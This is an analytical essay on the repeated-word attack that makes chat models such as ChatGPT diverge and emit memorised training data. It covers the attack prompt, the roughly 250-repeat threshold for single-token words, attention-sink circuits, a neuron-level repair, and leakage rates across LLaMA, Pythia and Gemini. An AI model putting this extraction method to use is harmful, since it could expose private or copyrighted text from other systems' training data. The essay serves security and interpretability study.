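Such a change is quite possible. According to Muennighoff and colleagues, most large language models before 2023 had trained for a single epoch, but Galactica's developers reported training their 120-billion-parameter model for 4.25 epochs, with performance improving throughout. In 2026, Chai and Xiong wrote that pretraining "increasingly repeats data". Still, a general trend is poor evidence about a single model whose training details are undisclosed, and Meta's figures of 2 and 15 trillion are token totals, which do not reveal the number of epochs.

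Heavy memorisation could instead be explained by model size. Nasr and colleagues tested three LLaMA-2 base models on about 1,000 completions each, and the emission rate rose from 0.7% at 7 billion parameters to 1.4% at 13 billion and 4.11% at 70 billion. If ChatGPT is a large model, it could have memorised a great deal without an unusual number of epochs. The epoch explanation is most useful if ChatGPT is small, as the argument about running costs assumes, because small models otherwise memorise less.

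Even a confirmed epoch count would explain only part of ChatGPT's behaviour. A chat model and its base model share one pretraining run, so both were pretrained on the same text the same number of times. In the LLaMA-2 test, the chat models had an emission rate of 0.0% at all three sizes, including the size whose base model reached 4.11%. The number of epochs cannot explain that difference. It also cannot explain why ChatGPT's rate rose about 150-fold when the prompt changed, because the weights stayed the same.

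Differences in the number of training epochs could help explain why one family of models has memorised more text than another. But some open models that have memorised plenty of text emit almost none of it when they stop repeating the word and produce other text, so memorisation alone is not enough for the repeated-word attack to work.

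## LLaMA 7B: does a repeated word act like the end of a document?

Memorisation alone does not explain why repeating a word made ChatGPT output its training data. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues suspected that the repetition had much the same effect as an end-of-text token, which a model learns to treat as a signal to ignore earlier text. OpenAI prevents users from inserting that token, but repeating "poem" many times might also make ChatGPT ignore the conversation and start a new document.

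This idea was tentative, and Nasr and colleagues later dropped it. In their 2025 paper, they kept the epoch explanation but left the cause of divergence to future work.

### How a model learns to reset

The end-of-text explanation depends on how the developer packs the documents. With plain packing, a model can attend to the previous document and has to learn to ignore it. *Graph Memory Transformer (GMT)* (2026) describes plain packing as close to the standard GPT-style set-up.

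The pipeline in the *Beam Model Technical Report* restarts token positions at each document boundary and confines attention to the current document, so the model never has earlier text to ignore. It also leaves the first token of each document out of the loss, so the model gets no practice at predicting that token from the end token before it. If the end-of-text explanation is right, a repeated word should disturb this model less than one trained on a plain stream. Researchers could check this by training two models that differ only in their packing.

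### After 250 repeats

ChatGPT did not provide token probabilities, so Nasr and colleagues used gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which did. They measured the probability that it would repeat a word again after a given number of repeats, and took the median over 40 words. For single-token words, this probability fell rapidly after about 250 repeats, from 90% to below 0.1%. For words of two or three tokens, it was still above 99% after several thousand repeats.

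ChatGPT showed the same split. It never diverged on a word of several tokens, but either kept repeating the word or replied that it "would not be productive" to do so.

This contrast counts against a simpler explanation, that the model loses track of its instructions as the output grows. A prompt's influence does fade. In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) gave a model two different prompts followed by the same human-written text and measured how far the model's internal states still differed. In trained models the difference shrank roughly as $t^{-\alpha}$ after $t$ tokens, with $\alpha$ between about 0.55 and 0.7 beyond the first layers, so ten times as much text left between 20% and 28% of the difference. But each repetition of a two-token word pushes the instruction back twice as far as a one-token word does, and the instruct model still kept repeating the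 two-token word. ChatGPT also diverged when the researchers prompted it with the token alone, without asking it to repeat anything forever.

Fading may still explain why ChatGPT did not go back to acting as an assistant after it stopped repeating the word. By then the user's message was several hundred tokens back, and none of the text after it looked like a conversation.

Repetition alone does not make a model diverge either. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave 16 open models almost nothing to write about, and some outputs began repeating a phrase of ten or more characters. In over 96% of those cases, the repetition continued until the output reached its limit. Phrases of that length usually take several tokens, so this fits the result for longer words. Divergence seems to require a run of identical tokens.

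The 250-repeat curve shows when the instruct model stops repeating the word, but not what it writes next. The model could stop because it treats the repetition as the end of a document, or because the repetition disrupts its predictions.

### Attention queries in LLaMA 7B

The researchers needed a model with public weights so they could examine its internals. They chose LLaMA 7B, which also diverges when it repeats a single token, and compared the repeated tokens with the model's start token.

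At each layer, a model represents every token by a list of numbers called a hidden state. The layer computes three further lists from it: a query, a key and a value. A token's query $q_i$ determines how much it draws on each earlier token. The weight it gives to token $j$ is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}},$$

where $k_j$ is the key of token $j$ and $d$ is the length of the lists. The layer then adds up the values of these tokens in proportion to their weights and uses the result to update the hidden state.

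Nasr and colleagues took the queries from LLaMA's last layer and measured the cosine similarity between each token's query $q$ and the start token's query $b$:

$$\cos(q, b) = \frac{q \cdot b}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}.$$

The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Over 100 samples, the repeated tokens' queries rapidly approached the start token's query as the run grew longer. The queries of tokens in ordinary text, which LLaMA had written from random prompts, did not.

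The researchers concluded that LLaMA's predictions after many repeats resemble its predictions after the start token. They reasoned that a model computes its next-token probabilities from the hidden state by a linear projection, so similar hidden states lead to similar predictions. That is true of the final hidden state, but they had measured queries. (A footnote adds that two tokens with the same value behave identically, which does not concern queries either.)

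The start token's query has no effect on what the model predicts after the start token. A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, and its attention weights add up to 1. The start token has nothing before it, so its attention weight on itself is 1 whatever its query is. But a repeated token with the same query could spread its attention over hundreds of earlier tokens, including the user's request.

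The similarity therefore matters only as imperfect evidence that the hidden states behind the queries are alike. Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers and the query copies only the first. The states (3, 5) and (3, −5) then have identical queries, although the second number might lead to completely different next tokens. The last layer also changes the hidden state after computing the query.

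A more direct test, which anyone with the weights can run, would compare LLaMA's next-token probabilities after several hundred repeats with its probabilities after the start token alone. A repeated two-token word would also be a stricter baseline than ordinary text, which differs from a repeated single-token word in many ways. The two-token word is just as repetitive but does not make OpenAI's models diverge. If its queries also approached the start token's, that similarity would be very unlikely to be the cause of divergence.

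Nasr and colleagues report that LLaMA 7B diverged without emitting training data, which makes it an awkward model for explaining a leak. The random-snippet test had shown that it memorised plenty of text. If repeating a word had really returned it to the start of a new document, it should have copied some of that text, perhaps at a similar rate. Either the reset was incomplete or the sample was too small to reveal any copying.

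### The first word of a new text

*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of what the original LLaMA wrote after repeating "poem". One turns into an essay about industrialisation in the 19th-century United States, which reads like the opening of a new document but soon gets stuck on the same few sentences. In the other, "poem" gives way to "poems", "poetry", "rhymes" and then an endless run of "rhyming", so the earlier text was clearly still influencing the output.

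The same paper contains a theorem that may account for both. Take a fixed prompt followed by $n$ copies of one token. As $n$ grows, the model's representation of the last copy approaches the representation it would give to that token alone, with nothing before it. The prompt has a fixed length, so its share of the attention shrinks. If attention were spread evenly, a prompt of 20 tokens followed by 500 copies would receive

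$$\frac{20}{20 + 500} \approx 4\%.$$

The prompt's influence also fades in ordinary writing, but there the model can still use the text written since the prompt, whereas in a run of identical tokens it can use only the repeated token.

According to this theorem, repeating "poem" puts the model in the state it would be in if a text had just begun with that word. The repeated word does not turn into a start token or an end-of-text token. This is a small change to the end-of-text explanation, but it fits the evidence better. A text that opens with "poem" is more likely than most to contain poetry, which would explain why the repeated word influenced the subject of ChatGPT's output. Few texts open with the same word twice, so the probability of another repeat should also fall sharply, as it did in the instruct model. The theorem does not apply to a two-token word, because repeating it never produces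 a run of identical tokens.

The similarity to LLaMA's start token also fits. Yona and colleagues found that the first attention layer marks whichever token comes first, whether or not it is the start token. A lone "poem" and a start token would then share this mark, which the paper traces to a small circuit in the early layers.

The theorem describes what happens as the number of repeats goes to infinity, while real models diverge after a few hundred or a few thousand repeats. Yona and colleagues found clear convergence in LLaMA-2 within 500 copies of words such as "cat" and "the", but they measured it only at the output of the first attention layer. They write that how this mechanism leads to leaked training data "remains unclear".

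### Start tokens and end tokens

Even a perfect match with LLaMA's start token would be indirect evidence about ChatGPT, because OpenAI's end-of-text token is used differently. It follows an earlier document that the model should ignore, whereas LLaMA's start token has no text before it.

Some developers use start and end tokens for different purposes. *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026) describes a pipeline that begins every training sequence with a start token, because Gemma-type models perform much worse without one. The pipeline fills any space left at the end of a sequence with end tokens, so a run of them in that data marks unused space, not the beginning of a new document.

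A model whose end-of-text token also serves as its start token, such as OLMo 2, would suit the experiment better.

### What models write from a bare boundary

If a repeated word reset ChatGPT completely, the model would write whatever it writes when given only a boundary token, and that text might not be memorised.

Researchers have long sampled from base models in this way, which they call unconditional generation. The prompt is empty, or in practice usually a lone boundary token, and the outputs vary only because the software picks tokens at random. Nasr and colleagues recount that early work on extraction used both empty prompts and random snippets of web text. The best-known example, *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), verified about 600 memorised passages from GPT-2, mostly by searching the web by hand. A base model can therefore leak training data from an empty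 prompt, though the figure doesn't show how often this happens.

*LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) found that text the small open models SmolLM and SmolLM2 generated from an empty prompt was also closer in meaning to their pretraining data than their continuations of 1,000-token passages were. The similarity generally fell as the compared stretches got longer, which suggests that the models were not simply reproducing documents. On this evidence, a reset would make ChatGPT's output more like web text in general, but would not by itself explain an emission rate of 3%.

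Chat models' further training affects what they write from a nearly blank start. Kwon and Zou gave models short openings such as "Actually," without the chat template. With the template, a model given "Let's think step by step." tended to ask what the user wanted to think through. Without it, the models wrote stories, exam questions, sermons and code, so removing the template was enough to stop them from acting as assistants, without any repetition. But what they wrote instead varied widely between model families. Programming and mathematics made up over half of what OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote, while Llama's most common subject was literature, at 9.1%. A result from LLaMA is therefore a poor guide to what ChatGPT would write.

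The choice of boundary also matters. In *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025), Barbero, Gu and colleagues prompted open models with only the opening of the chat template, up to where a user's message would begin. The models then invented the user's message. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, for example, wrote a request for help with an error in Python code. Developers typically introduce the template's markers only after pretraining, so the researchers expected the markers to bring out text from that later training.

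They tested this by prompting OLMo 2 13B with either the end-of-text token alone or that token followed by the marker that opens the user's turn, collecting 1,000 outputs from each prompt. For each output, they found the most similar example in the instruction-tuning data and scored its similarity in meaning, where 1 is a perfect match. The average score was 0.857 for the bare token and 0.892 with the user marker. The gap is modest, perhaps because OLMo 2's conversations also begin with the end-of-text token, so the bare token can come before a conversation as well as a web page.

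But close copies were rare. Barbero and colleagues also compared 100,000 outputs from the longer prompt with the training examples character by character, and a negligible share scored above 0.9, where 1 is an exact match. One generated question had the same wording as a training example but different multiple-choice options, and scored 0.986 for meaning but 0.699 for matching characters. Verbatim copies appeared in a separate experiment with Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B, a model trained by reinforcement learning to solve problems.

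If a repeated word imitates a boundary, the model's output should depend on the kind of boundary. A document boundary should lead to web text, while the start of a user's turn should lead to something like the developer's own training conversations. The text that Nasr and colleagues recovered from ChatGPT came from the web, which suggests a document boundary. However, they searched for matches only in pretraining datasets and, for a few hundred outputs, on Google, so they could not have recognised OpenAI's private training conversations if ChatGPT had also reproduced them.

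## The attention circuit that mistakes repetition for a beginning

The convergence theorem describes the state a model reaches after a long repetition, but not which parts of the model produce that state. Yona and colleagues looked for those parts in four open models from the LLaMA and Mistral families. They found a circuit (a small group of components that work together) that singles out the first token of a text. A long run of identical tokens activates it by mistake.

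### Why models form attention sinks

An attention layer contains many heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. For token $i$, a head outputs

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j, \qquad \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} = 1,$$

where $v_j$ is the value of token $j$ and $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight that token $i$ gives it. Because the weights must add up to 1, a head has to put its attention somewhere, even at a point in the text where it has nothing useful to add. In trained models most of that spare attention goes to one token, usually the first, which researchers call an attention sink.

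Sinks receive a large part of all attention. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* reports that 78% of the heads in Llama 3.1 405B give the start token at least 80% of their attention on average, compared with 46% of the heads in the 8-billion-parameter version.

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's values are much smaller than those of other tokens, so a head that attends to this sink adds little to the output. One head in Gemma 7B shows how a model can use this. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends to it and changes the hidden state considerably. Otherwise, the head attends to the start token and leaves the hidden state nearly unchanged.

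*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* argues that models need such idle heads because every layer blends information between tokens, and after dozens of layers the tokens' hidden states could become too similar to tell apart. Changing "greatest" to "best" in a prompt for Gemma 7B affected the other tokens' states much more when the start token was removed. The researchers also trained small models on texts of different lengths, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Those trained on 128-token texts formed almost no sinks, and those trained on longer texts formed many. None of these small models had chat training, so sinks can arise from pretraining alone.

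### How LLaMA-2 marks the first token

LLaMA models encode position by rotating each query and key, so an attention score depends on how far apart two tokens are, not on their absolute positions. LLaMA-2 therefore identifies the first token using the rule that a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

In LLaMA-2's first layer, Yona and colleagues found that a token's query is nearly at right angles to its own key. The token therefore gives itself a low score, puts most of its weight on other tokens and outputs mainly a blend of their values. The first token can attend only to itself, so it outputs its own value unblended:

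$$o_1 = v_1.$$

This difference marks the first token. After the first attention layer, a single neuron perfectly separates first tokens from later ones.

A neuron here is a unit in the layer's feed-forward part, which processes each token separately after the attention step. It responds to one pattern in the hidden state by adding a fixed list of numbers, scaled by the strength of its response. In the second layer of LLaMA-2 7B, two neurons, which Yona and colleagues call sink neurons, respond strongly to the mark and greatly enlarge the first token's hidden state.

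Other researchers have also found that the enlargement is sudden. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces it to a single layer. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, attribute it to one or two early steps in Llama and Qwen models. For LLaMA-2 7B, they point to the feed-forward part of the second layer, where the sink neurons are.

The enlarged state attracts attention because only a few of its entries are large. Before each attention step, the model rescales every hidden state to a standard size, which shrinks this state's other entries towards zero. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* that, after this rescaling, the largest entry for the first token in LLaMA-2 7B was about 260 times the average. The first token's key is therefore almost the same whatever the text is about. Many heads produce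 queries that match this key for nearly any token, so later tokens attend to the first one. A few steps near the end of the model cancel the large entries.

### What a run of identical tokens does

Suppose a text consists of one token repeated many times, with no start token. The rotation changes queries and keys but leaves values alone, so in the first layer every copy has the same value $v$. However a head distributes its weights, the result is

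$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v = v.$$

Each copy of the repeated token attends to the others, but all the copies have the same value $v$, so the weighted average of their values is still $v$. Every copy therefore looks like a first token after the first attention step. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, tested this on Llama 3.2 3B with runs of 64 identical tokens and found enlarged hidden states at every position.

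In a real prompt, the run comes after a start token and some instructions. If this prefix receives a share $p$ of the attention, and $u$ is the weighted average of its values, the last copy's output is

$$o = (1-p)\,v + p\,u.$$

The smaller $p$ is, the more the copy resembles a first token. If every token had the same attention score, a 20-token prefix would receive 29% of the weight after 50 repeats and 2% after 1,000.

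Assuming equal scores is a simplification that probably overstates how quickly the prefix's influence fades in LLaMA-2. The model's first-layer heads give higher scores to tokens that differ from the current one, which favours the prefix over the copies. Because weights depend exponentially on scores, a token that scores 3 higher than another gets $e^3$, or about 20, times the weight. With that advantage, a 20-token prefix would count for as much as 400 copies and would still hold 29% of the attention weight after 1,000 repeats.

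Kiya and colleagues' results also suggest that a small prefix has a large effect. When they put one different token before the repeated ones, the copies had ordinary hidden states, even though one token would get under 2% of the attention if it were split equally among 64. LLaMA-2 7B showed the same pattern with runs of 128 tokens, whereas Yona and colleagues needed about 1,000 repeats to produce sinks in that model.

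The convergence theorem extends the argument from the first layer to the whole model. For one layer, the state of the last of $n$ copies differs from that of the token alone by at most a constant divided by $n$, so doubling $n$ halves this bound. The constant grows with the length of the prefix and the spread of attention scores. Each further layer can magnify a small difference only by a limited factor, so the difference still approaches zero as $n$ grows. However, these factors may be large, so the theorem does not establish whether the difference becomes small before the model runs out of context.

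Yona and colleagues therefore counted the repeats needed to create sinks. As they added copies of a word, its hidden state grew until it was about as large as the start token's. In LLaMA-2's middle layers, repeated copies of "the" then drew about as much attention as the first token of an ordinary sentence. The table also shows how much their repair changed scores on five standard benchmarks, in percentage points.

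| Model | Tuned to follow instructions | Repeats needed | Sink neurons found | Benchmark changes after repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 7B | No | 450 | 1 | −1.83 to +0.26 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | No | 1,000 | 2 | −0.18 to +0.97 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Yes | 1,200 | 2 | −1.11 to −0.48 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Yes | 4,000 | 2 | Not reported |

Llama 3 needed almost nine times as many repeats as the original LLaMA, enough to fill about half of the 8,192 tokens it can process at once. Some sequences of different tokens also trigger the circuit.

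The circuit appears in two base models as well as two tuned ones, so chat training did not create it. This fits the base-model explanation, at least for this circuit. However, the study did not include the base versions of the tuned models, so it cannot show whether tuning strengthens or weakens the circuit.

### Ablation and repair

Large hidden states and sinks could occur together without the sink neurons causing either. To test this, Yona and colleagues ranked neurons by how much they added to the start token's hidden state, then ablated the top-ranked ones by setting their output to zero. In a test with 1,200 repeats, this made the hidden states of both the start token and the repeated tokens much smaller, so the same neurons enlarge both.

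Ablation is a poor permanent fix because it also removes the start token's sink, which the model needs. The repair instead records the sink neuron's activation at the second token, which is normally not a sink, and sets the neuron to that value at every later token. The first token keeps its large hidden state, and no later token can acquire one through that neuron.

The researchers call the effect on other tasks negligible. That is fair for the two LLaMA models, whose scores mostly moved by less than a third of a point, in both directions. Mistral's scores fell on all five benchmarks, by an average of 0.7 points, which looks more like a small but real decline.

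The ablation is good evidence that the neurons enlarge the hidden states of repeated tokens. There is much less evidence that the repair prevents divergence. Yona and colleagues show a few outputs, but they do not report how often the models diverged before and after the repair. The claim that enlarged states cause a model to abandon its task rests on those few examples.

### Support from later studies, and exceptions

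Li and colleagues set out to explain attention sinks, not repetition, and arrived at one of the same neurons in LLaMA-2 7B, number 7890. Their explanation concerns averaging. If a head averages $n$ unrelated values, each with variance $\sigma^2$, the result has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n},$$

so the output becomes less variable as a token draws on more of the text. The first token has nothing to average, so its variance stays at $\sigma^2$. So does the variance of an average of $n$ identical values, which is why a run of copies looks like a first token to the sink neurons.

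Researchers tested this by preventing a token in the middle of a text from attending to anything before it. That token became a new sink in both LLaMA-2 7B and Llama 3 8B. A sink also formed when they exaggerated how far a token's attention output differed from the average. Multiplying the whole output by the same factor did not produce one, so the circuit must respond to something more specific than the output's size.

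Kiya and colleagues forced a token to attend only to itself in five models and measured the share of heads that gave that token more than 30% of their attention on average. The share rose from 1% to 84% in LLaMA-2 7B and from zero to 51% in Qwen2 7B. Forcing self-attention in only the first three layers produced at least 90% of the effect in every model, which supports the idea that the circuit is in the early layers. Changing the first token's position encoding made little difference.

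Mistral fits this explanation less well. In Kiya and colleagues' test, the proportion rose only from 4% to 15%, and runs of identical tokens also had a weaker effect than in the Llama models. When a text began with the start token, 98% of Mistral's heads treated it as a sink, but only 3% treated the first token as a sink when the start token was missing. If Mistral's circuit depends so heavily on the start token itself, a state resembling that of a lone "poem" should not be enough to trigger it. Yet Yona and colleagues report that 1,200 repeats triggered it. The two groups used different versions of Mistral 7B, one of them tuned, which might explain the conflict.

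How developers use the start token in pretraining may determine whether other tokens can take its place. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, small models trained with a start token at the beginning of every input lost their attention sink completely without it. Models trained without a fixed start token formed a sink at whatever token came first. If the circuit causes divergence, repeating a word should be less likely to trigger it in models trained with a fixed start token.

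Yona and colleagues note that the behaviour of the first attention layer was unique to LLaMA-2. All four models have sink neurons, but the other three may recognise a first token in some other way.

Sinks can also form without sink neurons. Sun and colleagues removed the enlarged hidden states by changing how a model rescales them, and the sinks remained. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes further sinks that appear only in the middle layers of some models, too late for an early circuit to have created them directly. Some failures on repeated words don't involve sinks at all. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) found no abnormal attention pattern in models that miscounted a list of ten identical words.

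GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, is the exception that matters most for ChatGPT. It has a learned list of numbers for each position, which it adds to the token's hidden state before the first layer. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, replaced the first position's list with the second's, and average attention to the first token fell from 56% to 2%. Erasing the identity of the token in that position had almost no effect. GPT-2 thus has a direct signal for the first position that a word repeated later in the text does not receive.

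The convergence theorem does not cover models like GPT-2 because it assumes that position affects only queries and keys. In GPT-2, each copy of a repeated word starts with a different hidden state and therefore has a different value. OpenAI based GPT-3 on GPT-2's design and has not disclosed how ChatGPT encodes position. If ChatGPT still used GPT-2's method, the LLaMA circuit could not explain its divergence in the same way. Ran-Milo and colleagues also warn that a fix that targets one component may fail in models that form attention sinks differently.

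### From sinks to leaked text

Even in LLaMA-2, the circuit does not respond to every word. Repeating "Another", "bit" or "dust" produced no sinks, and Yona and colleagues do not know why. ChatGPT also leaked far more with some single-token words than with others, but nobody has shown that the two differences have the same cause.

Yona and colleagues looked for leaked text in Pythia 12B, whose training data is public. When they gave it 50 repeats of "as", it produced a short explanation of how 3D printing works. They matched this to a passage from a website in the training data, but the output only paraphrases it. The longest phrase the two share is five words, "model is then sliced into", far short of the 50-token standard. Many websites explain 3D printing in similar terms, so the model could have written the explanation without having memorised that page.

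The example is also weak evidence about the circuit, because the study does not identify any sink neurons in Pythia. Kiya and colleagues tested a smaller Pythia model, Pythia 1B, and its response to repeated tokens was the weakest and least consistent of their five models.

The step from attention sinks to leaked data is still unexplained, but a later observation may help. In *Retracing the Past*, Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025) found that when LLaMA-2 70B produced memorised text after a repetition, a sustained rise in its uncertainty about the next token came first. Other kinds of divergence usually lacked such a large, lasting rise. The researchers regard this uncertainty as necessary but not sufficient for a leak.

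The rise in uncertainty would fit a model that has returned to the state it was in after reading a single word, since a text that begins with "poem" could continue in many ways. If the model then happens to pick the opening words of a memorised passage, those words could prompt it to produce the rest. But no experiment has yet linked the sink neurons to the rise in uncertainty, or the uncertainty to the choice of a memorised opening.

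Researchers could test whether the sink neurons cause the leak by applying the repair to an open model that emits training text after a repeated word, then measuring the emission rate again. If the rate stayed the same, the sink neurons could not be the cause. If it fell, researchers would still need to check whether the model had stopped diverging or still diverged but no longer recited training text.

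## Open models and Gemini: frequent divergence, little leakage

Testing the repair in that way requires an open model that readily emits training text after a repeated word, and no open model in published tests has done so. Nasr and colleagues tried repetition on 12 open models with 1.3 to 65 billion parameters. Every model diverged at least sometimes, but the text that followed was almost never memorised. Google's Gemini models also diverged often and leaked little.

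### Twelve base models

The 12 models had no chat training, and therefore no assistant role, but they still stopped repeating the word. Divergence is thus not in itself a failure of chat training. Model size alone does not determine how often it happens either. OPT 1.3B and Pythia 1.4B are nearly the same size, but OPT diverged in 32.3% of cases and Pythia in 85.3%.

Leaks were far rarer than divergence. Two Pythia models, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, diverged into memorised text in less than 0.05% of cases, and LLaMA 65B did so in less than 0.14%. Yet LLaMA 65B has memorised plenty of text. When prompted with random Wikipedia snippets, it had an emission rate of 0.789% and produced 2.9 million distinct memorised sequences in a billion tokens of output.

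The two percentages for LLaMA 65B use different units. The emission rate is a share of tokens, while the repeated-word figure is a share of "cases", a term that Nasr and colleagues do not define. If a case is one generation (everything the model writes in response to one prompt), the two can still be compared, because the emission rate can hardly exceed the share of generations that contain memorised text. If 14 out of 10,000 equally long generations consisted entirely of memorised text and the rest contained none, the emission rate would be 0.14%, less than a fifth of 0.789%. In practice, a copied passage fills only part of a generation. When the researchers gave Llama 2 70B ordinary prompts, 9.64% of its completions contained memorised text, but that text made up only 4.11% of its tokens. The real gap for LLaMA 65B is therefore probably wider than fivefold.

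Ko and colleagues later made the comparison using a single measure. They gave three base models 500 prompts of each kind and counted the generations that contained a 50-token match with public pretraining data.

| Prompt | LLaMA 65B | Llama 2 70B | OLMo 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One token repeated | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| End-of-text token repeated | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Five tokens from Wikipedia | 7.0% | 8.6% | 1.4% |
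| Twenty random tokens | 7.4% | 10.8% | 1.2% |

When prompted with a repeated token, Llama 2 70B diverged from the repetition in 78% of 500 generations, or about 390, but leaked pretraining data in only one. When prompted with a Wikipedia snippet, it leaked data in 43 of 500.

Short outputs may have hidden some leaks. Ko and colleagues capped responses to their specially designed prompts at 512 tokens. If they used the same limit for repetition, a model that repeated a word 400 times had room for only two passages of the minimum length. But the earlier test on LLaMA 65B gave much the same result, so I would not attribute the whole gap to this limit.

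### Gemini

Nasr and colleagues also ran the test on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a chat model. It diverged in 44% of 3,750 generations, but only 0.35% of the tokens in those divergent generations were training text, compared with roughly 3% for ChatGPT. The researchers spent $113 on Gemini queries and recovered text from 23 training documents. They had spent $200 on ChatGPT and recovered 27,171 passages. A document can contain several passages, so the two counts aren't directly comparable, but that could explain only a small part of the difference.

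Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on the company's next two generations of models, describes a test of the same size, with 30 prompts for each of 125 single-token characters. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite diverged about 69% of the time and the Gemini 2.5 models about 59%. When a model did not diverge, it often refused to repeat the character or misunderstood the request. About 0.2% of the text emitted after divergence was memorised, and much of that was boilerplate code or web content.

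The use of single characters does not clearly explain the low rate. The choice of word mattered a great deal for ChatGPT, but the letters "b" and "j" were among the tokens that released the most training text, while "u" and "h" were among those that released the least.

Between Gemini 1.5 Pro and the later models, divergence became more common while the leakage rate fell. That fits the view that divergence and leakage are separate events, but the lower leakage may partly reflect less memorisation. When Google tested for discoverable memorisation on more than 700,000 training documents, the Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 models had much lower rates than its earlier large models. Neither study reports how often Gemini emits memorised text under ordinary prompts, so it is also unclear whether repetition released more text than normal use would have.

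Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) reports no memorisation or divergence test, although it does not claim to list every evaluation.

### Why stored text and divergence are not enough

The large LLaMA models are more informative than Gemini because their responses to ordinary prompts show that they have memorised a lot of text and emit it readily. Llama 2 70B also diverged on most repetition prompts, yet it leaked only once in 500 attempts. A model can therefore memorise a lot of text and diverge often, but still leak almost nothing in response to repetition prompts. Training for more epochs would not obviously change that, since the model had already memorised a lot.

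The result also complicates the base-model explanation. Base models leak almost nothing when prompted with a repeated word, but ChatGPT leaked training data at a rate closer to that of a large base model continuing a snippet of web text.

The explanation can still hold if ChatGPT went on to write ordinary web text after it stopped repeating, while the open models mostly did not. Ko and colleagues give some evidence for the point about open models, reporting that these models' outputs often still contained repeated sentences after divergence. A model that switches from repeating a word to repeating a sentence counts as having diverged, but it has little chance to begin a memorised passage.

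Chat training alone is not enough to make a model leak. Ko and colleagues found no verbatim leaks in 500 repetition prompts to each of three open chat models, Llama 2-Chat 70B, Llama 3 Instruct 70B and Llama 3.1 Instruct 8B, though the true rate for each model could still be as high as about 0.6%. Among OpenAI's chat models, the repeated-word prompt worked on ChatGPT but not on GPT-4.

### Entropy before a leak

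The rise in uncertainty that Ko and colleagues consider necessary for a leak is a rise in entropy. If the model gives token $u$ the probability $p_u$, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_u p_u \log_2 p_u.$$

A model in the middle of repeating "poem" might give "poem" a probability of 97% and three other tokens 1% each. The entropy is then about 0.24 bits. It would be 2 bits if all four tokens were equally likely, and 10 bits if 1,024 tokens were.

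The researchers plotted the entropy of Llama 2 70B's output token by token. After "dictionary", the model kept repeating the word. After "Debug", it diverged into meaningless text. After a euro sign, it diverged and recited the psalm that begins "The Lord is my shepherd". In this last case, a sustained rise in entropy came just before the recitation.

The entropy of a model that drifts into a memorised passage should rise and then fall. To have an even chance of reproducing 50 tokens in a row, a model must give each correct token a probability of about 98.6% on average, so its entropy must be low during the recitation.

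There is little evidence, however, that the rise in entropy is necessary. The paper shows the entropy for only one memorised output that follows a repetition, the psalm, and the results table records only one verbatim leak in 500 for that model and method. Even if half of all such leaks occurred without a rise, a single example would have a 50% chance of showing one. The psalm is also among the most widely copied texts on the web.

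The appendix gives average entropies, but for other kinds of prompt and without the number of cases. Ko and colleagues averaged the entropy over the five tokens before the memorised passage in generations that contained one, and over the first five tokens of the output in the rest. With random tokens as prompts, the average was 6.64 bits for generations with memorised text and 6.10 bits for the rest, equivalent to a choice among about 100 and 69 equally likely tokens. For chat models that the researchers had fine-tuned and then prompted with Wikipedia snippets, the averages were 7.21 and 3.81 bits.

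The second gap is large, but the two averages come from different places in the text. A Wikipedia snippet narrows down the words that can follow it, whereas a memorised passage may begin later, at a new sentence or paragraph, where the next word is harder for any model to predict. A better control would be the entropy at similar points in generations that did not leak. The averages also cannot show that a rise in entropy is necessary for a leak, because some leaks could have occurred without one even if the average is high.

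A model does not need to be uncertain to recite training data. If the prompt contains the true opening of a well-memorised passage, the model can continue it with high confidence from the first token. The rise in uncertainty may be necessary only when nothing in the prompt points to the passage.

### Lost, or starting a new document?

Ko and colleagues say in their title that models emit training data "when they get lost". On this account, repetition leaves the model without a clear continuation, and it sometimes produces memorised text. On the end-of-text explanation, the model starts a new document. The two accounts may describe the same event, because many continuations are also plausible at the start of a document.

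Entropy alone cannot show whether the model had started afresh or was merely uncertain, because it measures how widely the probability is spread and not which tokens receive it. Four common opening words with a probability of 25% each give 2 bits of entropy, and so do four stray punctuation marks with the same probabilities. The full list of next-token probabilities at the peak of the rise would help distinguish the two cases. If the model had started afresh, the list should closely match the one it produces after a lone boundary token, or after a boundary token and a single "poem". If it was merely uncertain, the list could be just as spread out but give more weight to tokens that seldom open a document.

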